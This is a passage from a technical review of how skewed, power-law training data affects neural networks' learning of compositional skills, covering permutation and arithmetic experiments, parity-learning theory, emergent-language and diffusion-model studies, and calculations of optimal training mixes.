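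The fourth task consists of computer-generated school maths problems with two to eight operations. A problem might give the numbers of several animals, such as gulls and whales, explain how the totals are related, and ask for the missing number. The skills are again numbers. A model with 124 million parameters learned faster at α = 1, both in ordinary arithmetic and arithmetic that wraps around at 211. For the ordinary version, Wang and colleagues discarded problems with answers above 1,000 or divisions that left a remainder. This made small numbers more common, which may have made the skewed data easier.

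The school maths solutions write out each step, so this task does not test implicit composition. Its result suggests that skew can also help when a model learns from a chain of thought. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) reaches a different conclusion in theory, for the task of multiplying a hidden set of +1s and −1s. It proves that uneven inputs make the task easy to learn without written steps, but that when the model trains on written steps, a larger mismatch between the training and test mixes always makes the result worse. The proof covers one task and one way of splitting it into steps, so it does not contradict the school maths result, but it is a reason not to assume that skew helps written reasoning in general.

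### How steep the skew must be

Wang and colleagues tried five exponents on the permutation task, ranking the permutations in dictionary order from 1 2 3 4 5 to 5 4 3 2 1. The frequencies below were calculated separately, not taken from the paper, and assume the full run of 200,000 steps with 256 problems per step.

| Zipf exponent | Most common permutation, share of all steps | Rarest permutation, appearances in training | Result |
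|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.8% | 1.7 million | Not learned |
| α = 0.5 | 4.9% | 910,000 | Not learned |
| α = 0.75 | 10% | 580,000 | Not learned |
| α = 1 | 19% | 320,000 | Learned |
| α = 1.25 | 30% | 150,000 | Learned |
| α = 1.5 | 41% | 64,000 | Learned |

Among the exponents that worked, a steeper skew made learning start sooner but slowed progress on the rare permutations. The model trained at α = 1.5 was ahead early on but was the last to learn the rare permutations. Zucchet and colleagues found the same trade-off with invented biographies, but their plateau was shortest at α between 0.6 and 0.8, a range that includes one of the exponents that failed in the permutation experiment. The best exponent therefore depends on the task.

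Even the rarest permutation appears about 64,000 times at α = 1.5. The models learned skills that were rare compared with others, but they saw each one far more often than a language model sees a fact that its training text mentions a few times. The experiment therefore doesn't show that skew helps a model learn a skill from a handful of examples.

### Which skills are frequent

Dictionary order puts the easiest permutations first, so skewed sampling gives the model many easier versions of the task. The top-ranked permutation, 1 2 3 4 5, is the identity, which leaves every object in place. At α = 1.5, at least three of the four steps are the identity in about 19% of problems, so those problems have at most one step that moves any objects. Under uniform sampling, this happens in about two problems per million. The first 24 permutations all leave the first object in place, so problems that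 use only these involve just four objects.

To check how much this matters, Wang and colleagues also ranked the permutations at random and in reverse dictionary order. At α = 1.5, the model still learned the task with both rankings, though slightly more slowly with the random one. At α = 1, it learned the task with the dictionary ranking but not with a random one. So skew can help without favouring easy skills, but it then has to be steeper than the table suggests.

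Earlier work on greatest common divisors also made easy items frequent. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) describes training on numbers drawn so that each digit length was equally common, which gives α = 1 over the numbers. Both numbers were below 100 in 11% of the training examples. Accuracy on the unchanged test had ranged from 61% to 97%, depending on the base used to write the numbers, and rose to between 94% and 99%. Because small numbers are easier, this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from skew and how much from easy examples.

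### Skew in coarse steps

Wang and colleagues tested whether making one group of skills common and the rest rare gives the same benefit. They put the permutations in dictionary order and divided them into between 5 and 60 equal groups. Group frequencies followed a power law with α = 1.5, but permutations within a group were equally common.

Finer groups worked better, but none worked as well as giving every permutation its own frequency. With 20 groups or fewer, the loss stayed close to the level of guessing. Even with 60 groups of two permutations, the loss fell by only about a quarter by the end of training. Grouping the relations in the questions about people also slowed learning compared with the full power law.

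The failure with 60 groups is surprising because each of the two most common permutations still made up about 21% of all steps, by the same kind of calculation as in the table. The top permutation made up 19% at α = 1, where the model succeeded. Having a few very common permutations is therefore not enough on this task. Wang and colleagues conjecture that fine differences in frequency help because the permutations are otherwise so alike, but they leave a precise study to future work.

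For the biographies, by contrast, a single group of "celebrities" was enough to train the shared circuit. In the permutation task, the model may need help telling the skills apart.

### Adding shorter problems

When Wang and colleagues mixed problems with one, two, three and four steps, the model eventually learned to combine four permutations even from uniform data. The loss still plateaued during training, but adding skew to the same mixture shortened the plateaus considerably and sped up learning.

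The failure under uniform sampling therefore applies to training only on four-step problems. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) gives another example of learning from mixed lengths. Its transformer was trained on sequences of 1 to 16 permutations of five objects and, with eight times the standard training budget, solved sequences of up to six permutations. The study used only 12 different permutations, which may also have made the task easier.

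Real text contains both short and long chains of reasoning, and the short ones probably give some of the help that the shorter problems gave here. In ordinary training, skew could therefore mostly speed up learning, as Wang and colleagues found with mixed lengths, rather than determine whether the model learns at all.

### Skew also repeats examples

Skewing the skills also makes identical problems more common. The following calculation is not in the paper. With 120 permutations and α = 1.5, the most common permutation has a probability of about 0.41, so the problem that uses it in all four steps makes up 0.41⁴, or about 2.9%, of the training data. That problem appears roughly 1.5 million times in the full run of about 51 million problems, or about seven times per batch.

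Two problems drawn at random are identical about once in 580 pairs at α = 1.5, compared with once in 207 million under uniform sampling. So the experiment changes both how often each skill appears and how often each example repeats. Some of the benefit in the permutation task could therefore come from repetition alone, as in Charton and Kempe's experiments.

Liu and colleagues separated the two effects in their task with hidden +1s and −1s. A small random dataset has slightly uneven inputs, so they trained networks on fresh examples with the same unevenness. This gave a much smaller speed-up than training on the small dataset. When they removed the unevenness from the small dataset, the speed-up remained. Fresh examples gave a large speed-up only when their inputs were as uneven as those in a sample of about 32 examples or fewer. The permutations are very uneven at α = 1.5, so these results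 don't rule out either explanation.

The runs with grouped permutations offer a partial check. With 60 groups, two random problems are identical about once in 7,300 pairs, compared with once in 96,000 at α = 1 with no groups. The grouped data contained about 13 times as many identical pairs, yet the model learned the task only from the ungrouped data. More repetition does not guarantee success on this task, but the comparison doesn't show that skew would work without any repetition.

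Repetition is a less likely explanation for the arithmetic result. If the three operations are equally common, the most frequent expression appears only about 70 times among the 10 million in training. There are only 400,000 possible questions about people, given 50 people and a choice of 20 relations at each of three steps, so any long training run repeats them many times, even under uniform sampling.

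A direct test would keep the skills skewed but discard any problem the model had already seen. Another would keep the skills uniform but repeat a random set of problems as often as problems repeat in the skewed data. Wang and colleagues report neither test in their ablations.

### What counts as a new combination

A model that solves an unfamiliar sequence of operations may be relying on a sequence in its training data that has the same effect. For example, sorting a word's letters and then keeping only the vowels gives the same result as doing the steps in the opposite order. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, argue that a sequence counts as new only if its overall effect is new.

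They trained small transformers on sequences of such operations and tested them on sequences left out of training. Models that had to answer directly scored 4% when no test sequence had even approximately the same effect as a training sequence, and 70% when every test sequence shared its effect with one. In another experiment, each operation replaced letters according to a random table, so different sequences had different effects. The models scored zero on new sequences, even those with only two steps. Adding an operation that does nothing made their scores nearly perfect, because several sequences could then have the same effect.

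The permutation task has this kind of overlap throughout. It allows about 207 million four-step sequences but only 120 overall effects, so the effect of any new sequence has already appeared in training. The model still has to compute which of the 120 is correct, and it can't do this for a new sequence by retrieving a memorized answer. Random sampling would have covered about 22% of all possible problems in the uniform run and fewer in the skewed run, yet only the skewed run succeeded. But the result doesn't show that skew helps a model produce effects that are absent from its training data.

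Pruthi and colleagues also made some operations more common than others at particular positions in the sequence. Accuracy fell steadily as the training mix moved away from uniform, both for models that answered directly and for models that wrote out the steps. Their test differed from that of Wang and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict theirs. Operations that were common at a position in training were rare there in the test, so the test gave extra weight to the operations that were rarest in training and was harder than a balanced test would have been.

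The models also had different problems. Those that Pruthi and colleagues trained had no trouble learning the sequences in their training data, and failed only on new ones. In the permutation task, the model trained on uniform data never left its initial plateau. Skew that works by helping a model leave a plateau would not help Pruthi and colleagues' models, because they were not stuck on one.

### A test with emergent languages

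An independent experiment found that the effect of skew depends on whether it applies to whole combinations or to their parts. In *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026) simulated a language passing from tutor to pupil over 50 generations. Each meaning is a string of 16 binary digits, which might represent features such as large or small and black or white, and each signal is also a string of 16 digits. Each pupil is a neural network that learns from 320 of its tutor's meaning–signal pairs, practises turning meanings into signals and back, and then becomes the next tutor.

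There are 65,536 possible meanings, so a language survives only if pupils can work out signals they were never taught. This is easiest when each digit of the signal stands for one digit of the meaning. With uniform data, the simulated languages developed this structure within about 20 generations and then stayed stable.

The researchers first made the frequencies of whole meanings follow a power law with α = 1. A stable, structured language still emerged by about generation 30. The most frequent meanings were the last to follow the language's rules, apparently because pupils could memorise them whole. De Ponte and colleagues compare them to the verb "to be", which is very common and very irregular.

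They then applied the skew to the individual digits. The most common digit was 1 in half of all meanings, the next in a quarter, and so on down to about 3% for the last. No stable language emerged. Pupils reproduced almost none of their tutors' signals exactly, although they learned the most common digits fairly reliably. De Ponte and colleagues suggest that pupils had little reason to encode the rarer digits because these were almost always 0 in training.

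This is evidence against a general rule that skewing the parts of a problem helps a model combine them. The experiment is the closest parallel to skewing the skills, and the models failed with skewed data at a task they could learn from uniform data. But this means there was no failure for skew to fix. Each pupil also learned from only 320 pairs, in which the rarest digit was 1 about ten times, and errors could accumulate over generations. By contrast, the permutation models had tens of thousands of examples of even their rarest skill and always learned from correct answers.

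### A test with generated images

Similar experiments have been run on image generators, which have to combine objects, colours and positions. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise. The models learned to draw a sphere and a cube in given colours, to place one sphere at a given angle from another, or to draw between one and ten spheres. A 100,000-image dataset was divided into ten categories, with 10,000 images each in the uniform version and between 3,000 and 22,550 each in the skewed version.

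Skew made little difference to colours and angles, on which the models scored above 90% with either mix, even with only 2,000 images. Counting accuracy was poor with 10,000 or 50,000 images, especially with skewed data, but recovered with 100,000 under both mixes. Crowded scenes hurt accuracy more than skew did, and restricting the spheres to fixed regions of the picture improved counting substantially.

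This study found no advantage for skewed data, but its skew was mild. The most common category appeared 7.5 times as often as the rarest, compared with about 1,300 times for the permutations at α = 1.5. Wang and colleagues also found no benefit from mild skew in the permutation task.

Jeong and colleagues tested new combinations, such as a colour and a sphere count that had never appeared together. Accuracy fell as they left more combinations out of training, most sharply for angles. But they used only uniform data in these tests, so the results don't show whether skew would have helped or hurt.

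The number of different combinations in the training data may matter more than how often each one appears. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) finds that, for a fixed number of images, training on more combinations helps a model produce new ones more than repeating the same combinations does. Skewed sampling tends to repeat combinations of common items, so the model sees fewer different ones. In the permutation task, this disadvantage was evidently smaller than the benefit of getting learning started.

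## Why equal frequencies can block the learning of combined skills

When all 120 permutations were equally common, the model in the permutation experiment never left its first plateau. To explain this, Wang and colleagues analyse a simpler task where they can calculate the training signal exactly. They find that the signal for each skill depends on how well the model already handles the other skills in the same problem. With equal frequencies, an untrained model handles none of them well enough for learning to begin.

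### Products of hidden signs

The task has d skills, each with a hidden value of +1 or −1. A problem lists k skills, drawn independently, and its answer is the product of their hidden values. For example, a problem whose four skills have the values +1, −1, −1 and −1 has the answer −1. The training data include each problem's skills and answer, but never the skills' separate values.

The learner keeps one adjustable number, or weight, for each skill, and predicts a problem's answer by multiplying the weights of its skills. The weights start as small random numbers of typical size r. Gradient descent then adjusts them to reduce half the squared difference between prediction and answer. If k is even, reversing the sign of every weight leaves all the answers unchanged, so the learner can settle on either set of weights.

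Under uniform sampling, knowing a few skills is of little use. Suppose there are 100 skills, each problem combines four of them (k = 4), and a learner knows ten. Only one problem in 10,000 uses only skills the learner knows. If the skills instead follow a power law with α = 1.5 and the learner knows the ten most common, that share rises to 47%.

### The first training step

Let p_j be the frequency of skill j, s_j its hidden sign and w_j the learner's weight for it. The expected loss depends on two sums over all the skills:

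A = Σ p_i w_i s_i

B = Σ p_i w_i²

A is the overlap between the learner's weights and the true signs, with common skills counting for more. B is the average squared weight. Because the skills in a problem are independent, the average of prediction times answer is A^k, and the average squared prediction is B^k. This gives

expected loss = ½(1 − 2A^k + B^k)

Raising w_j slightly changes A at the rate p_j s_j and B at the rate 2p_j w_j. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the weight by

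η k p_j (A^(k−1) s_j − B^(k−1) w_j)

The first term moves the weight towards the true sign if A is positive. If A is negative and k is even, it moves all the weights towards the reversed signs, which work equally well. The second term shrinks the weight towards zero, but it hardly matters when the starting weights are small. With 100 equally common skills, k = 4 and r = 0.1, the second term is about a tenth of the first. The useful signal for skill j therefore has size k p_j A^(k−1), ignoring its sign.

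At the start, the weights match the true signs only by chance, so A is typically about r√(Σ p_i²). The sum Σ p_i² is the probability that two random draws pick the same skill. With 100 equally common skills, that probability is 1%, so A is about 0.1r and the signal for every skill is 4 × 0.01 × (0.1r)³, or 0.00004r³. The same calculation gives the following values for skewed data.

| Zipf exponent | Chance that two draws match | Typical A | Signal for the most common skill | Signal for the rarest skill |
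|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 1% | 0.10r | 0.00004r³ | 0.00004r³ |
| α = 1 | 6% | 0.25r | 0.012r³ | 0.00012r³ |
| α = 1.5 | 21% | 0.45r | 0.16r³ | 0.00016r³ |

At α = 1.5, the rarest skill appears about 24 times less often than under uniform sampling, yet its first signal is about four times as strong because it usually appears alongside common skills, which dominate A. Too steep a skew removes this advantage. At α = 3, the rarest skill's first signal is only about a twentieth as strong as under uniform sampling.

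An optimiser such as Adam can enlarge a small signal, but it also enlarges the noise. When a problem contains a given skill, the update to that skill's weight has a typical size of r³ (ignoring the learning rate), and its direction depends on the other three weights, which are still random. Under uniform sampling, the average update is a thousandth of this size, so the learner would need about a million problems containing the skill before the average stood out from the noise. At α = 1.5, about 110 would be enough. Even for the rarest skill, this means training on about 70,000 problems in total, compared with 25 million under uniform sampling.

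The formula also suggests why adding shorter problems let the permutation model learn from uniform data. When k = 1, the factor A^(k−1) equals 1, so the signal is p_j, however poor the other weights are. With 100 equally common skills and r = 0.1, a one-step problem gives a signal 250,000 times as strong as a four-step problem.

The gradient is zero when every weight is zero. Apart from the two solutions, this is the only point where training could stop, and the loss around it is flatter for larger k. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that a different kind of model, which learns to multiply n signs, has a similar point, and the loss around it gets flatter as n increases.

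### The two theorems

The first theorem of Wang and colleagues concerns uniform data and a broad class of methods called correlational statistical query learners. These learners never inspect individual problems. They can only request the average of the answer multiplied by some function of the input, and they receive it with an error of up to τ. Gradient descent on squared error with fresh data belongs to this class. A learner that makes q such requests can bring the loss below a certain constant only if

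τ² ≤ (log(dq)/d)^(k/2)

An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n, so the learner needs roughly d^(k/2) examples unless it makes a very large number of requests. For 100 skills, that is about 10,000 examples at k = 4 and 100 million at k = 8, ignoring logarithmic factors. This conversion from τ to a number of examples is a standard rule of thumb, not part of the proof.

The proof relies on wrong guesses looking almost equally bad. Two sets of signs that agree on 60 of 100 skills have an overlap of 0.2, so for k = 4 their answers have a correlation of only 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. A huge number of sign patterns have almost no overlap with one another, and each average rules out very few of them.

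The second theorem concerns data that follow a power law with α above 1, and the learner described above, which multiplies one weight per skill. It assumes that

- k is even and stays fixed as the number of skills grows;
- the starting weights come from a bell curve with a small enough spread;
- the learning rate is small and the batches are large;
- the answers contain no errors.

With high probability, gradient descent then recovers every hidden sign, except that all of them may be reversed together. It needs about d^α steps with about d^α examples each, or about d^(2α) examples in total, ignoring logarithmic factors and the accuracy required. The number of steps and the number of examples per step both depend on the rarest skill, whose frequency is proportional to 1/d^α. The total number of examples still rises with k, but k no longer appears in the exponent of d.

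Uniform data contain plenty of information about the signs. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) point out in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, can efficiently learn products of signs. Each problem gives one equation for whether the number of −1s among its skills is odd or even. For 100 skills, a few hundred uniform problems would usually be enough. Skewed data would slow this method, because at α = 1.5 the rarest skill appears only once in about 600 problems. Skew therefore helps only learners that improve a guess little by little, such as gradient descent.

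### Three stages of learning

The update formula implies that training on skewed data has three stages. In the first, all the weights are small and the loss hardly changes, but the most common skills receive a strong enough signal to start growing.

In the second stage, learning the common skills strengthens the training signal for the rare ones. Once the learner has learned the ten most common of 100 skills at α = 1.5, A is about 0.83. If r was 0.1, the signal for the rarest skill is now about 6,000 times as strong as at the start. In the third stage, the learner has partly learned every skill, and progress is slow because the remaining errors are on skills that rarely appear in the training data.

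Wang and colleagues looked for these stages in the transformer that learned to combine four permutations. For the first stage, they plotted the loss along the two directions in which the model's parameters changed most during training. Near the starting point, the loss fell much more steeply with skewed data than with uniform data. This agrees with the theory, but in a successful run the loss will fall along the directions the parameters took anyway.

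For the second stage, they measured gradients on two sets of problems, in which each problem had one permutation from the rarest fifth. In the first set, the other three permutations came from the most common fifth, and in the second, they came from the middle three fifths. Once the model had begun to solve problems made up entirely of common permutations, the gradient was much larger on the first set, as the theory predicts if common skills make rare ones easier to learn.

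The measurement has two weaknesses. The permutations were in dictionary order, so the common ones were also the easiest, and either property could have produced the larger gradient. A large gradient also doesn't show that the resulting update makes the model better at the rare permutation. A stronger test would be to train copies of the model on each set of problems and compare how quickly they learn the rare permutations.

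The third stage is easier to see, because accuracy on the rarest two fifths of the permutations rose well after accuracy on the most common fifth. The researchers found a similar pattern in the questions about people when they grouped relations by frequency.

### How well the theorems fit the experiments

The two theorems prove an advantage for skew only when d^(2α) is smaller than d^(k/2), that is, when k is greater than 4α. Since α must be above 1 and k must be even, the shortest problems that qualify have six steps. The main experiments used k = 4 with α = 1 or 1.5, so the theorems do not predict their results. For 100 skills at α = 1.5 and k = 4, the second theorem guarantees success on skewed data with about a million examples, while the first sets a minimum of about 10,000 for uniform data.

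Uniform data are not necessarily better for four-step problems, because the million is an upper limit on what skewed data require, while the 10,000 is a lower limit for uniform data. The two theorems also define success differently, since the first requires only a moderately low loss and the second requires the learner to recover even the rarest sign. The calculation of the first training step is better evidence about the experiments, since it shows a large advantage for skew at k = 4.

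The second theorem is also limited because its learner already has the right form for the task. It stores one number per skill and multiplies them, whereas a transformer has to learn both what each permutation does and how to combine them. The theorem therefore shows that skew removes one obstacle, but not that a transformer can overcome the others.

The first theorem applies to squared error, but language models train on cross-entropy. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) finds the same difficulty for a wide range of loss functions and networks. If the possible target functions are nearly independent, the gradient carries little information about which one is correct, unless the inputs have a carefully chosen distribution.

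A proof that a family of functions is hard to learn may also reveal little about how hard one particular member is. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) notes that most hardness results for composition cover only the worst function in a class. This limitation matters for the permutation model, which has to learn one fixed rule, but not for the learner that multiplies weights, because its random starting weights favour no set of signs over another. The closest result is in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025), which concerns a single fixed product of signs under uniform inputs.

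How far the argument extends to ordinary reasoning depends on whether partial knowledge helps. It doesn't help in the permutation task, because if a model knows three of the four permutations and the fourth could equally well be any of the 120, every final arrangement is equally likely. In arithmetic, a model that is slightly wrong about one number may still get some digits of the answer right. This may be why the arithmetic model learned much of its task from uniform data.

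*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for models trained by rewarding correct final answers. When the task is to multiply signs, an incorrect chain of steps gives the right answer half the time, so the reward doesn't show which steps are right. In typical reasoning problems, a wrong step makes a correct answer less likely, so the model can learn from the reward which steps are right, and equal frequencies should be less of an obstacle.

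### Parities and biased inputs

For years, researchers had studied the closely related problem of learning parities. A parity is a function, like the one in Liu and colleagues' experiment, that multiplies a hidden set of k out of d bits (each +1 or −1). The learner can see every bit but has to find out which k matter, whereas in the sign task it can see which skills matter but has to find out their values.

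With uniform inputs, a parity is uncorrelated with any single bit or any other parity. A learner that has found 19 of 20 relevant bits therefore predicts no better than one that has found none. Cornacchia and Mossel explain that all wrong guesses look the same, so gradient descent may have to search a vast number of possible sets of bits.

When inputs are biased, a learner can find the relevant bits by comparing averages one bit at a time. Suppose the answer is the product of 20 relevant bits out of 100, and each bit is +1 in 97.5% of examples and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.95. Multiplying the answer by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of 19 bits, which averages 0.95¹⁹, or about 0.38. Multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of 21 bits, which averages about 0.34.

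*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes the effect as turning a single hard term into a staircase. If two bits have an average of μ, each can be written as μ plus a deviation z, and their product becomes

(μ + z₁)(μ + z₂) = μ² + μz₁ + μz₂ + z₁z₂

With uniform inputs, μ is zero and only the last term remains, so the learner has to find both bits at once. With biased inputs, it can first learn the terms that contain one bit, then use them to learn the product.

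But training only on biased inputs is not enough if the test inputs are uniform. In the example with 100 bits, a typical training string contains two or three −1s, while a typical test string contains about 50. Cornacchia and Mossel found that ordinary networks fitted the biased data perfectly but still made errors on uniform inputs. They solved this by training on biased inputs first and uniform inputs afterwards. They proved that a simple network trained this way, one layer at a time, can learn any parity of an even number of bits using computation whose exponent does not grow with k.

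A single fixed mix can also work. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) used uniform inputs for half the examples. In the other half, the relevant bits were all +1 or all −1, and the rest were random. If the number of relevant bits is odd, each one equals the answer in every example from this second half. The network picks out these bits in the first gradient step and learns to combine them in later steps. But to build this mix, a developer must already know which bits matter.

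### Positive distribution shift

Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, give a general framework for such results. They keep the test mix and the correct answers fixed, and ask whether a different training mix can make learning easier. They call a change that does so a positive distribution shift. It helps mainly by reducing the computation that learning requires, even when the original data already contain enough information.

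In one experiment, a small network had to learn the product of 25 out of 50 bits, with up to 5% of the training answers wrong. After a million steps, networks trained only on uniform inputs or only on strongly biased inputs failed a test on uniform inputs, while a network trained on an equal mixture of the two passed. The researchers conclude that the overall mix matters and that the order of the examples is not essential.

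They also prove that a simple algorithm can learn any parity from about d² examples (ignoring a logarithmic factor) drawn from a similar half-biased, half-uniform mix. The mix does not depend on which bits are relevant, and the algorithm still works when some answers in the training data are wrong. For a simplified form of gradient descent, their proof requires about d⁹ examples.

The framework separates training mixes by what a developer must know to build them. A mix that depends on the function being taught can reveal that function. For example, the frequencies of certain inputs could encode a description of it, and the learner could ignore the training answers. The researchers regard this as a form of cheating, so they also study mixes that depend only on the general type of function. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no mix of this second kind can make efficient learning possible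 for every function that a reasonably small circuit computes.

*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) shows that training on a different mix from the test can improve results, even when each training mix is paired with its best efficient learner. The proof assumes that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. In one construction, the answers to a few special inputs reveal the key to the whole function, and uniform sampling almost never includes those inputs. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the example depends on some inputs being far more informative than others, and leaves open whether more natural examples exist.

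When skills are ranked at random, power-law sampling does not reveal answers in this way, because a skill's frequency carries no information about its hidden sign. Ranking permutations in dictionary order, however, uses knowledge of which ones are easy.

A power-law mix also includes every skill, but it may almost never combine several rare ones. At α = 1.5, the expected number of problems in the full permutation run that draw all four permutations from the rarest fifth is less than one. In a balanced test, one problem in 625 does so. The model still learned to combine the rare permutations, so it must have learned them from problems that mixed them with common ones. The networks trained only on biased bits did not generalise in a comparable way. The transformer may have done better because it could learn each permutation separately and reuse the same method of combining them.

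### Whether the skew must follow a power law

The first-step calculation doesn't require a power law. The frequencies affect the starting overlap only by changing the chance that two draws match, and a single common skill can raise that chance. Suppose one skill makes up 45% of draws and the other 99 are equally common. The chance of a match is about 21%, the same as under a power law with α = 1.5, but the signal for each rare skill is 13 times as strong as the signal for the rarest skill under that power law. In the sign task, one very common skill should therefore work better than a power law.

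The chance of a match also affects the length of the plateau in the earlier attention model with one frequent item. If we treat the remaining inputs as spread evenly over d directions, that length is inversely proportional to the square root of the chance of a match. In the sign task, the corresponding delay depends on a higher power of that chance when k is larger, so skew has a greater effect on longer problems.

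A power law with α above 1 is useful when there are many skills because the chance of a match stays roughly constant as the number of skills d grows, while the frequency of the rarest skill falls only as 1/d^α. If each skill were half as common as the one before, the chance of a match would also stay constant, but the rarest of 100 skills would practically never appear.

At α = 1, close to the value for words, the chance of a match shrinks slowly as the number of skills grows, from 6% for 100 skills to 0.8% for a million. Under uniform sampling, the chance for a million skills is 0.0001%. The second theorem excludes α = 1, but judging by these figures, much of the benefit would probably remain.

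The sign task predicts the opposite of what happened in the permutation experiments. The chance that two draws match was 11% with the 60 groups from which the model failed to learn, but only 6% with the ungrouped power law that succeeded at α = 1. The ranking of the skills also has no effect in the sign task, although it mattered for the transformer at α = 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that finer differences in frequency help a model past further flat regions of the loss. The sign task can't show this because it has only one such region. Testing the idea would require a model task in which skills are related to one another, as permutations are.

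## When a flatter training mix is better

The case for skew depends on common skills making rare ones easier to learn. If a model learns each item separately, the training mix should usually be flatter than the test mix. In *Shift is Good*, Medvedev and colleagues calculate how much flatter, starting with the earlier example of the exam on European and Chinese history.

### The best mix for independent items

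Let p_i be item i's share of the test and q_i its share of training. Out of N training examples, about q_i N are examples of item i. If the error on an item with n examples is 1/n^β, then

expected error = Σ p_i / (q_i N)^β

One more example of item i lowers this sum by about β p_i / (q_i N)^(β+1). If that gain were larger for one item than for another, a developer could reduce the error by moving training from the second item to the first. At the best mix the gain is therefore the same for every item, which requires

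q_i proportional to p_i^(1/(1+β))

With β = 1, a student should divide study time in proportion to the square root of each topic's weight on the exam. The square root of 0.9 is three times that of 0.1, so a student with 100 hours should spend 75 on European history and 25 on Chinese history. This gives an error of 0.9/75 + 0.1/25, or 1.6%, which is 20% lower than the 2% from a 90/10 split. With β = 1/2, the best split is about 81/19, and it lowers the error only from 12.6% to 12.3%.

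If the test follows Zipf's law with exponent α, the best training mix also follows it, but with exponent α/(1+β). In the earlier example of 1,000 items with α = 1, if β = 1, the best training exponent is 0.5, and this mix gives about half the error of the natural mix. Uniform training gives the same error as the natural mix, so flattening the data completely eliminates the gain.

Under the formula, uniform training gives the lowest error on a balanced test. Training on the 1,000 items at α = 1 would give almost four times as much error. Wang and colleagues found that skewed training did better on balanced tests, so the assumption that a model learns each skill separately must not hold for their tasks.

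The gains from flattening are modest in this model, because the best mix lowers the error by a constant factor and doesn't change how fast the error falls as training data grows. For a test with one dominant topic and 99 minor ones, and β = 0.28, the best mix reduces the training data needed by at most about a quarter.

The best mix also depends on how difficult the items are. If one item's error is always twice as high as another's after the same number of examples, it should get the share it would get if it were twice as common in the test. If some items have a smaller β, so that their errors fall more slowly, their combined share of the best mix approaches 100% as total data grows.

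Medvedev and colleagues prove that some training mix other than the test mix is almost always better. With three or more independently learned items, training on the test mix is best only for a negligible set of test mixes, unless training has no effect on any item. That set includes the balanced mix when all items are equally difficult.

The formula also holds if transfer is uniform, meaning every example helps with every item by the same amount, because that help depends only on the total number of examples and not on the mix. But the formula doesn't cover transfer from common skills to rare ones, which Wang and colleagues describe.

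### The best mix for facts

Flattening helps much more in the seen-once model, where a single exposure teaches a fact for good. Suppose the training mix gives a fact an average of m exposures. The chance that it never appears is about e^(−m), so a small increase in m lowers the expected error in proportion to p_i e^(−m). Making this gain equal across facts gives

average exposures = ln(p_i / c)

where c is a cut-off frequency that depends on the amount of training. Facts rarer than c get no training at all. Among the rest, exposures grow only with the logarithm of frequency, so the mix is nearly flat.

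With α = 1.5 and 1,000 training draws, the cut-off falls at about the 670th fact. Under the flatter mix, the most common fact gets about 10 exposures, compared with 383 under the natural mix, and the 100th gets about 2.9 instead of 0.4. The next table extends the calculation to larger amounts of data, assuming an unlimited supply of facts and a test that follows the natural mix.

| Training draws | Facts seen, natural mix | Facts seen, best mix | Error, natural mix | Error, best mix |
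|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 140 | about 400 | 9.4% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | about 660 | about 4,000 | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | about 3,000 | about 40,000 | 2.0% | 0.44% |
| 1,000,000 | about 14,000 | about 400,000 | 0.9% | 0.14% |

Here the best mix makes the error fall faster as the amount of data, N, grows. Medvedev and colleagues prove that its error is proportional to 1/N^(α−1). At α = 1.5, this is 1/N^(1/2), compared with 1/N^(1/3) under the natural mix. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as much data instead of 1,000 times as much.

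The best mix leaves out the most obscure facts, those beyond the cut-off. With 1,000 draws, the natural mix would teach the model about 30 of them by luck. But the test rarely includes any of them, so the same amount of training covers more of the test when used on moderately common facts.

To build this mix, a developer has to know how common each fact will be in the test. Medvedev and colleagues suggest estimating the frequencies with a rough classifier that sorts examples into topics or languages. That could work for broad categories, but it is much harder for individual facts. A fact seen once in the training data may be moderately rare or may never come up again, as Feldman's theory of memorisation shows.

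### Skills with written steps

Medvedev and colleagues also tested a flatter mix on composition. They invented 100,000 skills, each with a name such as CourtClientCheck and a random table that maps each digit to a digit. Each problem gives a starting digit and a list of 10 to 50 skills to apply in order, and the model writes out the result of every step.

In the test, the skill of rank i appeared with probability proportional to 1/(i + 50)^1.5. Adding 50 to the rank flattens the distribution among the most common skills, so the top skill accounts for about 1% of steps, compared with 38% under a plain power law with α = 1.5. Skills at the other end are still extremely rare, and the rarest appears about once in 9 million steps.

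One model, with about 50 million parameters, trained on problems with the same skill frequencies as the test. In the other model's training data, 30% of the sequences contained short examples that applied one skill to one digit, with every skill equally common. The second model needed only about 40% as much data to reach the same accuracy.

Rare skills matter here because the problems have many steps. If a model gets each step right with the same probability, its chance of solving a k-step problem is that probability raised to the power k. To solve 90% of 50-step problems, it must get about 99.8% of steps right. The 10,000 most common skills account for about 95% of steps, but about 92% of 50-step problems use at least one skill from outside that group.

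These skills also resemble facts, because a model can't work out one random table from the others and has to store a million separate answers, ten for each skill. The number of exposures to each skill therefore matters more than it would for skills that follow a common rule, such as adding different numbers.

The added examples had a flatter mix of skills than the test problems, but they were also simpler, so some of the speed-up may have come from training on one skill at a time. Adding single-skill examples at the test's own skill frequencies instead would show how much of the improvement came from flattening.

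### Comparing the two papers

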